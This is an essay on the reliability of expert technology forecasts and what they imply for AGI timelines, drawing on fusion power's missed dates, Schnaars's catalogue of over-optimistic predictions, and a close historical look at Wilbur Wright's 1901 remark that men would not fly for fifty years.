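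A false quotation may still reflect an opinion that people held. In 1946 Charles Galton Darwin, who ran Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that one machine might be enough for the whole country. History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM* cites a magazine's report that the prevailing view in 1950 was that eight or ten "electronic brains" would satisfy everyone. But in a 2004 study summarised by IT History Society, Steven Schnaars and Sergio Carvalho read what people had published about computers between the mid-1940s and 1964 and found that experts underestimated them only before 1950. Expectations then became wildly optimistic, and from about 1958 fairly realistic. They call the Watson quotation a misleading picture of expert opinion. It reflects the pessimism of the 1940s but leaves out the excitement that followed within a few years.

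Shapiro thinks that spectacularly wrong predictions are "usually apocryphal" and that people make them up to feel cleverer than the authorities. Selection adds to the problem, because people who invent quotations can make them as short, confident and wrong as they like. Suppose that ten fakes are added to the imaginary archive. Fakes would then make up half of the apparent failures in the good record, but about 2% in the bad record. A high share of fakes among famous quotations might therefore suggest that real failures are scarce, but only weakly, because fakes are catchier than real quotations and people who debunk quotations choose the suspicious ones to check.

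Yudkowsky's essay links to a list of eminent people who called heavier-than-air flight impossible. Aird looked up the first and last quotations on the list. He found support for the first, but for the last he found only other pages that repeated it without a source. He expects that many scientists did say such things and that a large share of the quotations may be false. Ord's and Yudkowsky's main cases have much better sources than the patent myth, so fake quotations weaken long lists of quotations more than they weaken those cases.

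### What Aird's critics said, and his answers

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, commented on *Failures in technology forecasting?* that everything Aird had checked turned out to be accurate. He argued that Aird had no evidence that the Fermi and Wright stories meant anything other than what Ord and Yudkowsky took them to mean, and was offering speculation instead of facts. Aird answered that he had mostly quoted Ord's own footnotes, so it would have been odd to find Ord in error. He was claiming only that the cases are less clear evidence than the two writers imply, not that they are no evidence.

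Gwern's reply partly answers the doubts about individual stories, but it does not address the point about selection, because four accurate stories of failure would be just as easy to find in the good record.

Another commenter thought Aird had underrated small samples. Someone who has no idea what a sweet weighs learns a lot from weighing one from the packet, because that shows whether the answer is nearer 1 gram or 1,000. The commenter likewise found it very informative that experts had confidently called a technology far off when it was days or months away. Aird agreed that a first observation can be valuable, but thought representativeness matters more here than the number of cases, and he edited his post to say so.

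The imaginary archive supports his point. A wrong statement picked at random favours the bad record by 50 to 1, but one that somebody searched for favours neither record. The commenter is right, though, that hand-picked failures show how badly wrong experts can be, which is useful even if we don't know how often they are wrong.

Kokotajlo replied that two surprises, flight and nuclear weapons, among perhaps 100 really important inventions already make a rate of at least 2%. This is the most serious challenge to the claim that hand-picked cases can't show how often surprises happen. He conceded that he had no principled way to judge importance, but he thought both inventions might be in the top 20, which would raise the minimum to 10%.

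Aird called this a good point that he hadn't considered. He replied that it concerns the most important technologies, whereas Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if their claims covered technology forecasts in general. His reading of the texts is fair, but it is a weak defence in the case of AGI, which would surely be among the most important technologies.

Survivorship is a harder problem for the 2% figure, because Kokotajlo's 100 inventions all exist. Suppose that experts also dismissed 900 equally momentous ideas that nobody has managed to build. Then two dismissals out of 1,000 ended in a surprise, or 0.2%. The 2% is still a rough minimum for the chance that AGI, if it arrives, will catch almost everyone unprepared. But estimating how likely AGI is to arrive soon when experts say it won't also requires counting the ideas that never worked.

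Kokotajlo also proposed a better sample, drawn from technologies that the research group AI Impacts had collected because they broke sharply with earlier trends, such as through a sudden jump in performance. AI Impacts had not chosen them for how much they had surprised anyone, and researchers could look up what experts had expected in each case. Sharp breaks probably surprise people more than gradual progress does, so the sample would still lean towards surprises, but much less than a list of famous mistakes. Aird liked the idea but thought that, given Muehlhauser's difficulties with old forecasts, some versions would be hard to carry out.

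The last objection was that anyone can excuse a failed forecast afterwards. Aird had found a reason to discount each case: the forecast provoked the discovery, came across badly, concerned secret military work, or survives only in a later recollection. A commenter doubted that these flaws were worse than those of the average twentieth-century prediction. With so many excuses available, no failure would ever count. The commenter thought the real question was whether today's experts state their predictions clearly enough that nobody could excuse a very wrong one.

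Aird said this had improved his thinking. He acknowledged that the flaws might matter little in practice, or might point to particular reasons to distrust experts. He repeated that the selection of the cases was probably the bigger problem.

People who collect failed forecasts can also benefit from the freedom to reinterpret, since they can count an exasperated remark as a forecast. Muehlhauser quotes a 1964 prediction that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A chess program that beat the world champion might count, or the prediction might require something much closer to AGI, so it could be listed as a success or a failure. To prevent this, someone would have to decide which statements count as forecasts, and what would make each one wrong, before looking at how any turned out.

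## The opposite view: fusion power and other technologies promised too early

The famous stories are about people who expected too little of technology, but Steven Schnaars's 1989 book *Megamistakes* covers technologies that forecasters promised and that went nowhere. Schnaars is the marketing professor whose later study of computer forecasts showed how misleading the Watson quotation is. According to *Flawed Forecasts*, The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, he examined dozens of studies and found that only about 20% of the forecasts proved accurate. In 1967, serious business forecasters expected human hibernation and cities lit by artificial moons before the end of the century. One of the studies he examined came from TRW, the corporation that later used the fake patent quotation in its advertisements.

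Schnaars thinks forecasters fall in love with a technology and forget to ask who would pay for it. Others also see excessive optimism as the usual mistake. *The Perils of Prediction* lists some well-known timid forecasts, then calls overpredictions "a larger and more influential category". *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* describes technology forecasts as generally far too optimistic, except those for computers and wireless telephones.

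If technologies are usually promised too early, Wright and Fermi are exceptions, and a promise of AGI within a few years deserves more suspicion than a statement that it is decades away. People who want to build something may well promise it too early because they need money, and a near date attracts more of it than a distant one. They also know their own plan far better than the obstacles they haven't met yet. Fusion power is the example critics mention most, and its record is long enough to examine in detail.

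### What a fusion reactor has to do

Fusion joins light nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Like fission, it releases a great deal of energy, but it is much harder to start. A neutron has no electric charge, so it can drift into a uranium nucleus at room temperature, which is why Fermi could build a reactor by stacking bricks. Hydrogen nuclei are positively charged and repel each other. They fuse only if they collide at enormous speed, which in practice requires heating the fuel to about 100 million degrees. At that temperature the fuel is a *plasma*, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and contact with a solid wall would cool it.

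The plasma also has to be dense enough, and to keep its heat for long enough, that the fusion reactions repay the energy spent on heating it. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration, gives the requirement as a product:

density × energy confinement time

The confinement time is how long the plasma holds its heat. At a given temperature, the product of density and confinement time has to reach a threshold, so a plasma half as dense must hold its heat for twice as long. For deuterium and tritium, the threshold is at least ten times lower than for any other fuel that ERDA considered.

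Researchers have tried to reach the fusion threshold in two main ways. Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma in a magnetic field, often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Inertial confinement uses lasers to crush a pellet of fuel so hard that much of it fuses before it flies apart. Reaching the threshold gives *break-even*, where fusion releases as much power as it takes to heat and confine the plasma. A power station has to do much better than break-even for years, at a price customers will pay.

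### Bhabha's two decades

Homi Bhabha, an Indian physicist, presided over the United Nations' first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, in Geneva in 1955. In his opening address, he predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner". Time's *The Atomic Future* reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975. Some scientists at the conference thought the prediction highly optimistic, but Bhabha insisted it was conservative.

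Bhabha's own words, printed in full in IAEA (2008), a booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency, are vaguer than *Time*'s version. He added that the world's energy problem would be solved for ever once his forecast came true, so he clearly meant something that could power cities, and nobody has built that in the 71 years since. Without that addition, a generous judge might say the forecast came true in 1971, when, according to the same booklet, a German laboratory heated a fusion plasma to 100 million degrees.

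Bhabha admitted that the technical problems were formidable, but he reminded his audience that less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi first released atomic energy in a reactor. He used one of the surprise stories as a reason to expect fusion soon, and it misled him. According to the IAEA booklet, reactors and bombs had developed so quickly that some people saw fusion as simply the next achievement of nuclear science.

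### The ZETA announcement

Three years later, British scientists seemed to be well ahead of Bhabha's schedule. *Sixty years ago* (2018), from the international fusion project ITER, describes their work on ZETA, a ring-shaped machine at the Harwell laboratory. In August 1957 its operators filled it with deuterium, and on the evening of the 30th it began to produce large numbers of neutrons, a possible sign of fusion.

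John Cockcroft, who headed the programme, announced the result to 400 journalists on 24 January 1958. In his prepared statement, he said that nobody had definitely proved that the neutrons came from fusion. When the journalists pressed him, he said he was "90 percent certain" that they did. The next day's headlines included "A Sun of our own!" Few people noticed a comment by the American physicist Lyman Spitzer, published alongside the results, that the numbers did not fit the theory. Less than four months later, the Harwell team announced that the neutrons had come from instabilities in the plasma.

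R. S. Pease, a former head of Britain's fusion laboratory, writes in the foreword to *Fusion Research in the UK 1945–1960* (Hendry and Lawson, 1993) that excitement had overridden the leaders' judgement. He adds that the affair left a lasting impression on politicians and the public.

ZETA isn't strictly a failed forecast, because Cockcroft was wrong about something that had already happened. He was 90% confident that fusion had worked, the same confidence Fermi had in 1939 that a chain reaction would not work. Both were wrong, but we can't tell from either case whether physicists lean towards pessimism or optimism.

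### What the specialists said in 1958

By September 1958, when the second Geneva conference ended, leading specialists were much more cautious than the headlines. The IAEA booklet quotes several of them. Peter Thonemann, one of the founders of the British programme, expected it to take ten years to learn whether fusion could generate electricity and another ten to learn whether it could do so economically. Cockcroft agreed. Edward Teller, who had worked on the hydrogen bomb, thought fusion power was possible but did not believe it would be of practical importance in the twentieth century, though he allowed that this might be "much too conservative". An IAEA official wrote in an internal memorandum that industrial fusion was very far away, if any of the existing approaches worked at all.

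Teller was right, but the booklet's foreword reverses his view and credits him with predicting that people could exploit fusion energy before the century ended. Stories about over-promising need as much checking as quotations about the Patent Office.

The caution of 1958 also weakens fusion as an example of experts promising too early. Bhabha's broken promise and Teller's excellent forecast came from the same field within three years of each other, so a writer can make the field look wrong or right by choosing which one to quote. A fair account of what experts expected would have to include both, and would probably put most experts somewhere in between.

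Eduard Hintz, a German physicist who joined the field in 1956 and later directed a laboratory, explains in the booklet where many of the round numbers came from. Journalists would not accept "we don't know" as an answer. Fusion scientists therefore said "20 years or more", because nobody could predict what would happen over such a long time. Hintz thinks it may have been a mistake to give numbers at all.

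Yudkowsky takes "fifty years" to mean "I don't see how to do the thing", and the fusion scientists' "20 years" seems to have meant much the same. People now quote the fusion forecast as an example of experts' optimism because fusion still hasn't arrived, but they would quote it as an example of pessimism if fusion had arrived in 1963. Fusion is therefore evidence against the claim that technologies generally come sooner than experts say, but it gives some support to Yudkowsky's other claim, that experts' sense of how far off a technology is carries little information. Teller is a partial exception, since Hintz suggests that Teller's experience of other large nuclear projects had taught him how complex the task was, though people may remember his forecast mainly because it came true.

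### Dates that depended on money

Fusion researchers often reply that they gave their dates on the condition that somebody would pay. The American plan of 1976 supports them. ERDA set out five levels of funding and attached a date to each for a demonstration reactor, one that would lead readily to commercial plants:

| Level of funding | Expected demonstration reactor |
|---|---|
| Research at an arbitrary steady level | Perhaps never |
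| Moderate growth | Early 21st century |
| Aggressive | Late 1990s |
| Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s |
| As much as researchers could use effectively | Around 1990 |

A slower programme would not have saved much overall, because it would have had smaller annual budgets but paid its staff for more years. The planners estimated the total cost from 1978 onwards at about $16.2 billion for moderate growth and $20.1 billion for the fastest programme, in 1978 dollars.

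*Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) describes what became of the plan. Dean chaired the group that drew it up, so he has an interest in defending it, but the budgets he cites are a matter of record. In 1980 Congress passed an act that called for a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant around the end of the century, but the energy crisis was ending and the government never carried the act out. U.S. Department of Energy (1985) explained that changes in the country's energy and economic circumstances required new priorities. By 1990 the United States had spent about $11 billion on fusion since the programme began, compared with the 1976 estimate of about $36 billion, in the same dollars, for the whole programme.

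Around 1990, an expert panel recommended aiming for a demonstration plant in 2025, assuming that the annual budget would rise from $318 million to $620 million by 1996. Congress provided $244 million that year, 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*. Congress also ordered the department to close the country's largest tokamak and withdraw from ITER.

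The lack of a reactor in the late 1990s therefore does not refute the forecast, because nobody met its condition. The country ended up much closer to the scenario in the top row of the table, where the planners had warned that a practical system might never be built.

Lack of money doesn't explain all the delays. Dean says that laser fusion, which the department's defence programmes paid for, was considerably better funded. It got a multi-billion-dollar laser, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California. When Dean wrote in 2004, its builders aimed to ignite a fuel pellet around 2010. In December 2022, about twelve years late, NIF first got more energy out of a pellet than its lasers had put in. The 1976 planners had also assumed that each machine would produce good results before the next one began, which extra money could not have guaranteed.

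The funding condition matters less to someone who only wants to know when a technology will arrive. A scientist who predicts it by 1998 if Congress funds the work isn't wrong when the money doesn't come. But a reader who plans for 1998 has made a mistake, because they also needed to forecast whether Congress would fund it.

### Is fusion always thirty years away?

Physicists have joked for decades that fusion is thirty years away and always will be. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, offers a harsher version, based on sixty years of listening to briefings. When the research programmes were ten years old, the reactor was said to be ten years away; after twenty years it was twenty years away, and after thirty it was thirty. Counting from 1952, the promised dates would be 1972, 1992 and 2012, so the date moved two decades later with each decade of work. This is one man's recollection,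 and hindsight may have shaped it.

Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, looked for written evidence. They collected 45 statements published between 1985 and 2022 about how far off fusion was, separated those about a first demonstration plant from those about commercial plants, and fitted curves to the numbers. They report four points from the curve for demonstration plants. Adding each wait to its year, counting back from 2022, gives the date it implied:

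| Year | Years until a demonstration plant | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Between 1992 and 2012 the implied date slipped by about 29 years, more than the 20 it would have slipped in the joke, where it moves back one year every year. Between 2012 and 2022 it didn't slip at all. The date would hold steady if forecasters had finally got it right, but a wrong forecast can also hold steady for ten years. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is no longer true and that progress is accelerating.

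Their evidence is too weak for much confidence in either conclusion. A straight-line fit shows no statistically significant trend for either kind of plant. The curve fits better, but for demonstration plants it accounts for only about a third of the variation between statements. About a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke. One is a book written to dispel the notion that fusion is always fifty years away, which the authors recorded as a forecast of fifty years.

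Takeda and colleagues defend this by assuming that writers who repeat the joke choose a number that reflects their own expectations. This may be partly right, because the number has changed from 25 or 30 in 1986 to 50 in the versions from 1996 to 2011, and back to 30 from 2018. But people also repeat jokes as they heard them. Takeda and colleagues acknowledge that their search was not systematic. Takeda is also chief strategist of a fusion company, as Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?* notes.

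### Where fusion stands in 2026

NIF reached a milestone in December 2022, when its lasers delivered about 2 megajoules of energy to the pellet and fusion released about 3. But the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the electricity grid, about a hundred times the energy fusion released. Later shots have released more, but NIF is still an experiment that fires one shot at a time. A laser fusion power station would need far more efficient lasers that could fire at pellets continually, and a way to turn the heat into electricity.

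Magnetic machines have been close to break-even for much longer. By the mid-1990s, tokamaks in the United States and Britain had each produced over 10 million watts of fusion power, according to Dean, though they were built to sustain it for only a few seconds. ITER, now under construction in France, is meant to sustain fusion power for much longer, but it will not generate electricity. Its 2020 schedule put the first burning plasma, one that fusion keeps hot, in 2035 at the earliest. In 2024 its managers moved the start of operation with deuterium and tritium to 2039.

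Private companies promise to be faster. Takeda and colleagues cite a 2022 industry survey in which three out of four companies expected to generate fusion power during the 2030s. A 2021 article they collected described a private company that planned to start operating a plant in 2025 and hoped to sell reactors early in the 2030s. No company has yet supplied electricity from fusion to a grid. It is too soon to judge the promises about the 2030s, but they come from firms that need investors, in a field with a poor record of meeting target dates.

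*Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (Belfer Center, 2024, updated January 2026) rejects the "breathless publicity" suggesting that commercial fusion could arrive within 10–20 years. The author may well be right, but after fifty years of delays we would hear the same scepticism even if fusion were about to arrive. Yudkowsky raises the same difficulty about dismissals of flight.

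### Late, unwanted or impossible

Until it arrives, a late technology looks the same as one that will never work. *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, a collection of passages from Schnaars's book, includes his account of the fax machine, which shows how much the verdict can depend on when it is given. In 1968, several American companies thought the fax machine was about to boom. Businesses were using only 4,000 of the machines for correspondence, and one executive predicted sales of 500,000 within a few years. But the machines were expensive and took an entire day to send ten sheets of paper. Sales took off in the 1980s and reached nearly 300,000 in 1987. A critic writing in 1978 could have listed the fax machine beside fusion, but by 1988 it had succeeded, about twenty years later than predicted.

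AT&T's Picturephone failed for a different reason. The device worked, and the company that tested it loved it, but few customers would pay so much to see the person they were calling. Forecasters in the late 1960s had expected 100,000 Picturephones by 1975 and 3 million by 1985. Schnaars described the device in 1989 as awesome, amusing and essentially unwanted. Video calls have since become ordinary on computers and smartphones, so the forecasters were right that people would make them but badly wrong about when and on what devices. The *Christian Science Monitor*'s reviewer joked about the prediction that robots would mow our lawns, but shops now sell robot mowers.

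In 1972 forecasters expected Goodyear's moving pavements to become a $6 billion business in the 1980s, but sales never came near that figure. Engineers could build them without much difficulty, but hardly anyone wanted to buy one at the price being charged.

These cases differ from fusion in why the forecasts failed. The Picturephone and the moving pavement could do what their makers promised, but forecasters misjudged demand. Everybody can see the use of unlimited energy, but getting a fusion reactor to work is hard. Schnaars's record is therefore better evidence about how soon people will buy AI products than about how soon researchers could build an AGI.

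He also made one large exception for computing, which he considered the only industry in which dazzling predictions had consistently come true. In 1962 John Mauchly, a computer pioneer, predicted that businessmen would carry personal computers in their pockets by the 1980s, and Schnaars considered the portable computers of that decade close enough. He thought such forecasts succeeded because prices had fallen and performance had risen steadily for decades. This exception makes it awkward to cite *Megamistakes* against predictions of AGI, which would presumably run on computers, although AI also has a history of promises made too early.

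### Why fusion can't settle the matter either

People cite fusion because it disappointed, so it is as hand-picked an example as flight. The kind of statement each side collects also determines which mistakes it can find. Someone who says a technology will arrive by 1975 can only be wrong by being too early, while someone who says it won't can only be wrong by being too late. Schnaars studied promises of growth, so he was bound to find mostly optimism among the failures, just as people who collect dismissals are bound to find pessimism.

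Fusion does support the more modest claim that not every important technology follows the path of Fermi's reactor, since one counterexample is enough to show this. Bhabha made the mistake of expecting that they all would. He knew the physics, he could point to a recent success in a neighbouring field, and there was no known scientific reason why fusion should be impossible, but he could infer very little from these facts about when fusion power would arrive.

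### Where the three views part

The three views disagree partly about history. Yudkowsky's argument relies on the stories about Wright, Rutherford and Fermi being right about what they meant, and Aird doubts that the record is so clear. The over-promising view also relies on stories. Bhabha's holds up well, but one version of Teller's doesn't.

They also differ over who was surprised. The public can be surprised by news of a technology that a small group had expected for years, or feel cheated of one that many specialists never promised. Asking insiders is a sensible response to a surprise story if they usually know what is coming, but it helps much less if they were surprised too, as Yudkowsky says Wright and Fermi were.

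Yudkowsky, Schnaars and Aird differ on how often forecasts fail and in which direction. Yudkowsky thinks important technologies very often look distant until just before they arrive, Schnaars thinks most technologies arrive late or never, and Aird thinks we can't tell from the usual examples. Yudkowsky and Schnaars could both be right, because Yudkowsky starts from inventions that were actually built, while Schnaars starts from ones that people promised.

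People who agreed completely about the past could still disagree about whether AGI is like any of these cases. Fermi had to raise one number above 1, and he knew how to measure it. Fusion researchers also had a threshold to reach, but they spent decades learning how plasmas behave before they could approach it. People who expect AGI soon tend to think the problem is like Fermi's, while those who expect it late tend to think it is like fusion.

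## Whether flight surprised its inventors: Wilbur Wright's remark of 1901

The story that Wilbur Wright thought flight was fifty years away comes from Wilbur himself, seven years after he supposedly said it. On 5 November 1908 he accepted a gold medal from the Aéro-Club de France in Paris. According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, he confessed in his speech that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville "that men would not fly for 50 years", and two years later they were making flights. He said he was so shocked by his mistake that he had refrained from all prediction since.

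He seems to have told the story partly as a joke, to excuse himself from forecasting what aeroplanes would do next. In the same speech he said there was no need to look too far ahead, because people could already see that the future would be magnificent. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Wilbur Wright* words the confession slightly differently, perhaps because of translation, but also gives the figure as fifty years.

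### Fifty years, a lifetime or a thousand years

Wilbur gave another version, which appears undated in Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years*. He wrote that the brothers considered their 1901 experiments a failure and that he predicted "men would sometime fly, but that it would not be within our lifetime". He was 34 and Orville had just turned 30, so the prediction implies a wait of close to fifty years. It also shows that he expected people to fly eventually, but not soon.

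*The Wright Brothers* (Kelly, 1943), a biography that Orville authorised, gives a more dramatic version, in which Wilbur declared on the way home that man would not fly within a thousand years. Kelly doesn't name his source, but Wilbur had died in 1912, and Orville read and corrected the manuscript. Mississippi State University also traces the thousand years to Orville's memory, and compares such phrases to the fish that got away. Time magazine presents the remark as a direct quotation from Wilbur, in words that differ from Kelly's.

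A critic on the website of WTTW, a Chicago broadcaster, accuses Orville and Kelly of playing down Wilbur's leading role. In Kelly's account, Wilbur is ready to give up and Orville soon builds the device that rescues the project, so Orville may have had a reason to remember his brother's despair as total. But this is a guess, and the number could also have grown innocently over forty years.

### Why the 1901 glider was so discouraging

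The Wrights ran a bicycle shop in Dayton, Ohio, and tested their gliders near Kitty Hawk, on the coast of North Carolina. They worked out how much their wings should lift from published figures, including a table by Otto Lilienthal, a German who made about two thousand glides before a fall killed him in 1896. Wright (1901), in *Some Aeronautical Experiments*, the printed version of a lecture, explained that the new glider should have carried him in a wind of 17 miles an hour with its wings tilted up only 3 degrees. His figures give this sum:

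lift = area × (wind speed)² × 0.005 × 0.545

308 × 17² × 0.005 × 0.545 ≈ 243 pounds

The 0.005 was the accepted coefficient for wind pressure on each square foot of a flat surface facing the wind. The 0.545 was Lilienthal's figure for the share of that pressure a curved wing receives at 3 degrees. The glider and pilot together weighed 240 pounds, so the wings should have been just big enough. But the wind would not support even the 100-pound glider at that angle.

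Wilbur later blamed several errors. He thought his wind gauge had read nearly 15% too high, the coefficient was at least 20% too large and Lilienthal's figure was nearly 50% too large. Lift depends on the square of the wind speed, so correcting the gauge reading alone would reduce the expected lift by about a quarter. All three corrections reduce it to about 102 pounds (243 ÷ 1.15² ÷ 1.2 ÷ 1.5), and he thought that placing one wing above the other lost a little more. At Kitty Hawk he had not yet separated these causes and knew only that the machine gave about a third of the lift he had calculated.

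The steering went wrong too. The brothers balanced the glider by twisting its wings, so that one side met the air at a steeper angle and rose. But in free flight the steeper wing sometimes sank. Kelly explains that this wing met more resistance, which slowed it down and reduced its lift by more than the steeper angle had added. They had missed this when they flew the glider as a kite, because the ropes kept both wings moving at the same speed.

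Yet the Wrights had, as far as they knew, broken the distance record with a glide of 389 feet. Octave Chanute, an engineer and authority on gliding, watched some of the flights and assured them that nobody had done better. Unlike Chanute, who was comparing the glider with other people's, the Wrights were comparing it with their calculations.

### What Wilbur wrote in the following weeks

On 22 August, the day he got home, Wright (1901) reported in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* that the sinking wing "completely upsets our theories" of turning. He very much doubted that the brothers would return to their camp in October. The letter contains no forecast, though it is gloomy enough to fit the story. Chanute (1901) answered the next day that they had performed "quite an achievement", and soon invited Wilbur to address the Western Society of Engineers in Chicago. According to *Kitty Hawk in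 a Box*, Wilbur was inclined to refuse until his sister Katharine hounded him into accepting.

Wright gave the lecture on 18 September, four weeks after coming home. He divided the difficulties of flight into building wings, powering the machine, and balancing and steering it. He said that the first two were already solved to a certain extent, and that once somebody solved the third, "the age of flying machines will have arrived", because everything else was of minor importance. He estimated that an engine of 6 horsepower weighing 100 pounds would probably be enough to carry a man, and called such an engine "entirely practicable". He guessed that the first flying machines would go at not much more than 20 miles an hour.

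This doesn't sound like a man who expected to wait until 1951. He gave no date, and he could have believed that the one remaining difficulty, balance, would take fifty years to overcome. But he thought the brothers had made progress on it, since they had shown that a very large glider could be controlled almost as easily as a small one.

The printed lecture isn't a perfect record of Wilbur's mood in September. Few speakers would tell a room of engineers that their subject was hopeless, and he revised the text before it appeared in December, by which time the brothers had begun new experiments. But his letters also show that he had not lost interest. On 26 September he was rechecking the summer's kite tests against his notebook, and on 18 October he complained that a colleague's measurements from the camp were "invariably too favorable".

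### What changed in two years

In Chicago Wilbur had said that the best published figures for air pressure on wings contained serious errors. Kelly writes that this alarmed Orville, who wanted to be sure before they contradicted eminent scientists. Orville blew air through a wooden box about eighteen inches long and balanced a small curved surface against a flat one. One day of tests suggested that the figures were wrong.

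The brothers then built a better wind tunnel, six feet long, with a fan driven by a gas engine and a balance made from bicycle-spoke wire and hacksaw blades. In a little over two months they tested more than 200 types of wing at angles of up to 45 degrees. They finished before Christmas, about four months after Wilbur's remark, and could use the resulting tables to design a wing that would produce the lift they expected. Kelly's claim that nobody could have built a practical flying machine without this knowledge is hard to prove, but the tunnel did let two men with little money correct their mistakes without building a new glider each time.

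Their 1902 glider lifted well. Its vertical tail was fixed at first, but they turned it into a movable rudder linked to the twisting of the wings, so that the pilot could correct the drag of the wing set at the steeper angle. They made hundreds of glides that autumn. By then they had largely solved the balancing problem that Wilbur had singled out in Chicago.

The engine and propellers took most of the following year. No manufacturer offered a suitable engine, so the brothers and their mechanic, Charlie Taylor, built one that gave about 12 horsepower and weighed about 180 pounds. It was twice as powerful as the engine Wilbur had thought sufficient in 1901, partly because the machine had become much heavier. The brothers found no theory of ships' propellers that they could use, so they treated each blade as a wing travelling in a spiral and designed it from their wind-tunnel figures.

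Whatever Wilbur Wright felt in August 1901, powered flight did not surprise him when it came. By late 1903 the brothers had little doubt left. In letters from Kitty Hawk, Wilbur reported glides of 43 seconds and then a first trial of the powered machine on 14 December, which was only a partial success. In the letter about the trial, he told his family that there was "now no question of final success". On 17 December the brothers made four flights, the longest covering 852 feet in 59 seconds.

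### Forecast, faulty memory or frustration

*Failures in technology forecasting?* gives three alternatives to the view that Wilbur made a serious forecast and got it wrong. He may have invented the story to make his achievement seem more impressive, his memory may have changed over the years, or he may have been venting frustration. Aird had no documents from 1901 to help him choose between them.

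Wilbur probably didn't make up the remark. He told the story more than once, his letter of 22 August confirms that he was discouraged at the time, and Orville also remembered a hopeless remark. Orville isn't an independent witness, because he had decades to absorb his brother's version, but he was with Wilbur that summer and apparently never disputed the story.

Memory may well have affected the number. The three versions give fifty years, a lifetime and a thousand years, and no letter or diary from 1901 has settled which is closest to what Wilbur said. Hindsight bias would normally have made him remember predicting a shorter wait. But people also exaggerate stories they enjoy telling, and Orville seems to have done so.

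Frustration best fits the evidence. Wilbur had spent weeks with a machine that didn't perform as the textbooks predicted, and according to Kelly he was ready to give up the experiments. A year earlier, in a letter quoted in Smithsonian Education's *Research and Experiment*, he had told his father that he believed flight was possible and saw a slight possibility of fame and fortune in it. Four weeks after the remark, he told the engineers that one great difficulty remained. He may have been sincere on the way home, but he didn't hold that opinion for long.

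Wilbur was also thinking of giving up, so his remark may partly have been a forecast of how long flight would take without him. Chanute argued that if the brothers stopped, it would be a long time before anyone else came as near to a solution, and Kelly thinks they might have stopped without Chanute's encouragement. But even without the Wrights, flight would hardly have taken until 1951, since Alberto Santos-Dumont flew a powered aeroplane in Paris in 1906.

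This supports one part of Yudkowsky's argument and weakens another. In August 1901 Wilbur really didn't see how people could fly, because he could not explain why his wings failed. By Christmas he could, and when he estimated fifty years he had no indication of how soon that would be. But the remark is poor evidence of what experts say when asked for a considered opinion. If an engineer had questioned Wilbur in Chicago, he would probably have given a more hopeful answer, and nobody would now cite it as an example of surprise.

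### What the famous sceptics denied

The public doubted that people could fly. In a 1909 deposition, quoted in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur recalled that people treated human flight as "the standard of impossibility" and said of any hopeless task that a man might as well try to fly. The FAA's *A Legacy of Greatness* quotes the *Washington Post* of Christmas Eve 1897: "It is a fact that man can't fly." Lilienthal had already made his two thousand glides by then, so the newspaper must have meant something more than gliding downhill.

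Lord Kelvin, the most celebrated British physicist of the time, supposedly declared that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible. In a letter of December 1896, he refused to join the Aeronautical Society, writing that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith in aerial navigation other than ballooning" and expected no good results from the trials he had heard of. He didn't claim that physics forbids flight, and he offered no argument for his opinion. In an American newspaper interview in 1902, he went further and said that no aeroplane would ever be a practical success. The popular quotation is therefore closer to the interview than to the letter.

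Simon Newcomb, an eminent American astronomer, did give reasons. In "Is the Airship Coming?", which *McClure's Magazine* printed in September 1901, the month of Wilbur's lecture, he argued that a machine able to carry even one man from place to place at will would require some new metal or new force. He argued partly from size. If you double every dimension of a flying machine, its weight rises eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so each square foot of wing has to carry twice the load. The Wrights had met this problem as boys, when they built larger copies of a toy helicopter and found that the bigger ones would not fly. The rule is correct, but it shows only that some size limit exists. Newcomb needed good figures for engines and wings to know whether a machine carrying a man was above that limit.

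He returned to the subject in *The Independent* in October 1903, less than two months before the first flight. He asked whether flight might be a problem that people can never solve, and how a pilot held up only by his speed could ever stop. The Wrights had answered the second question in 1900 by landing on sand at more than 20 miles an hour while lying flat, without hurting themselves or damaging the glider.

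Newcomb's most famous statement is more limited than people often assume. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes him as thinking it had been shown that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could make a practicable machine for flying *long distances*. A flight of 852 feet doesn't refute this, but the 1911 journey by air from St. Louis to New York that the magazine was reporting does, so he was still badly wrong about useful air travel.

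The *New York Times* editorial of 9 October 1903 is the easiest to misread. Two days earlier, a full-size flying machine built by Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had fallen into the Potomac River. The editorial writer joked that if birds needed thousands of years to evolve wings, mathematicians and mechanics might take one to ten million years to produce a machine that really flew. Although the contempt was real, the number was not a serious estimate, so we can't infer from it what date the writer would have given if asked. Some retellings also contain mistakes. An IFLScience article about the editorial gives the distance the Wrights flew, 852 feet, as their maximum height.

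### Contemporaries who were more hopeful

Langley had expected success. In May 1896 one of his unmanned steam-powered models flew more than half a mile, and in 1897 he wrote that "the great universal highway overhead is now soon to be opened". He was right about the timing, but the Wrights succeeded first. His full-size machine failed again on 8 December 1903, nine days before they flew.

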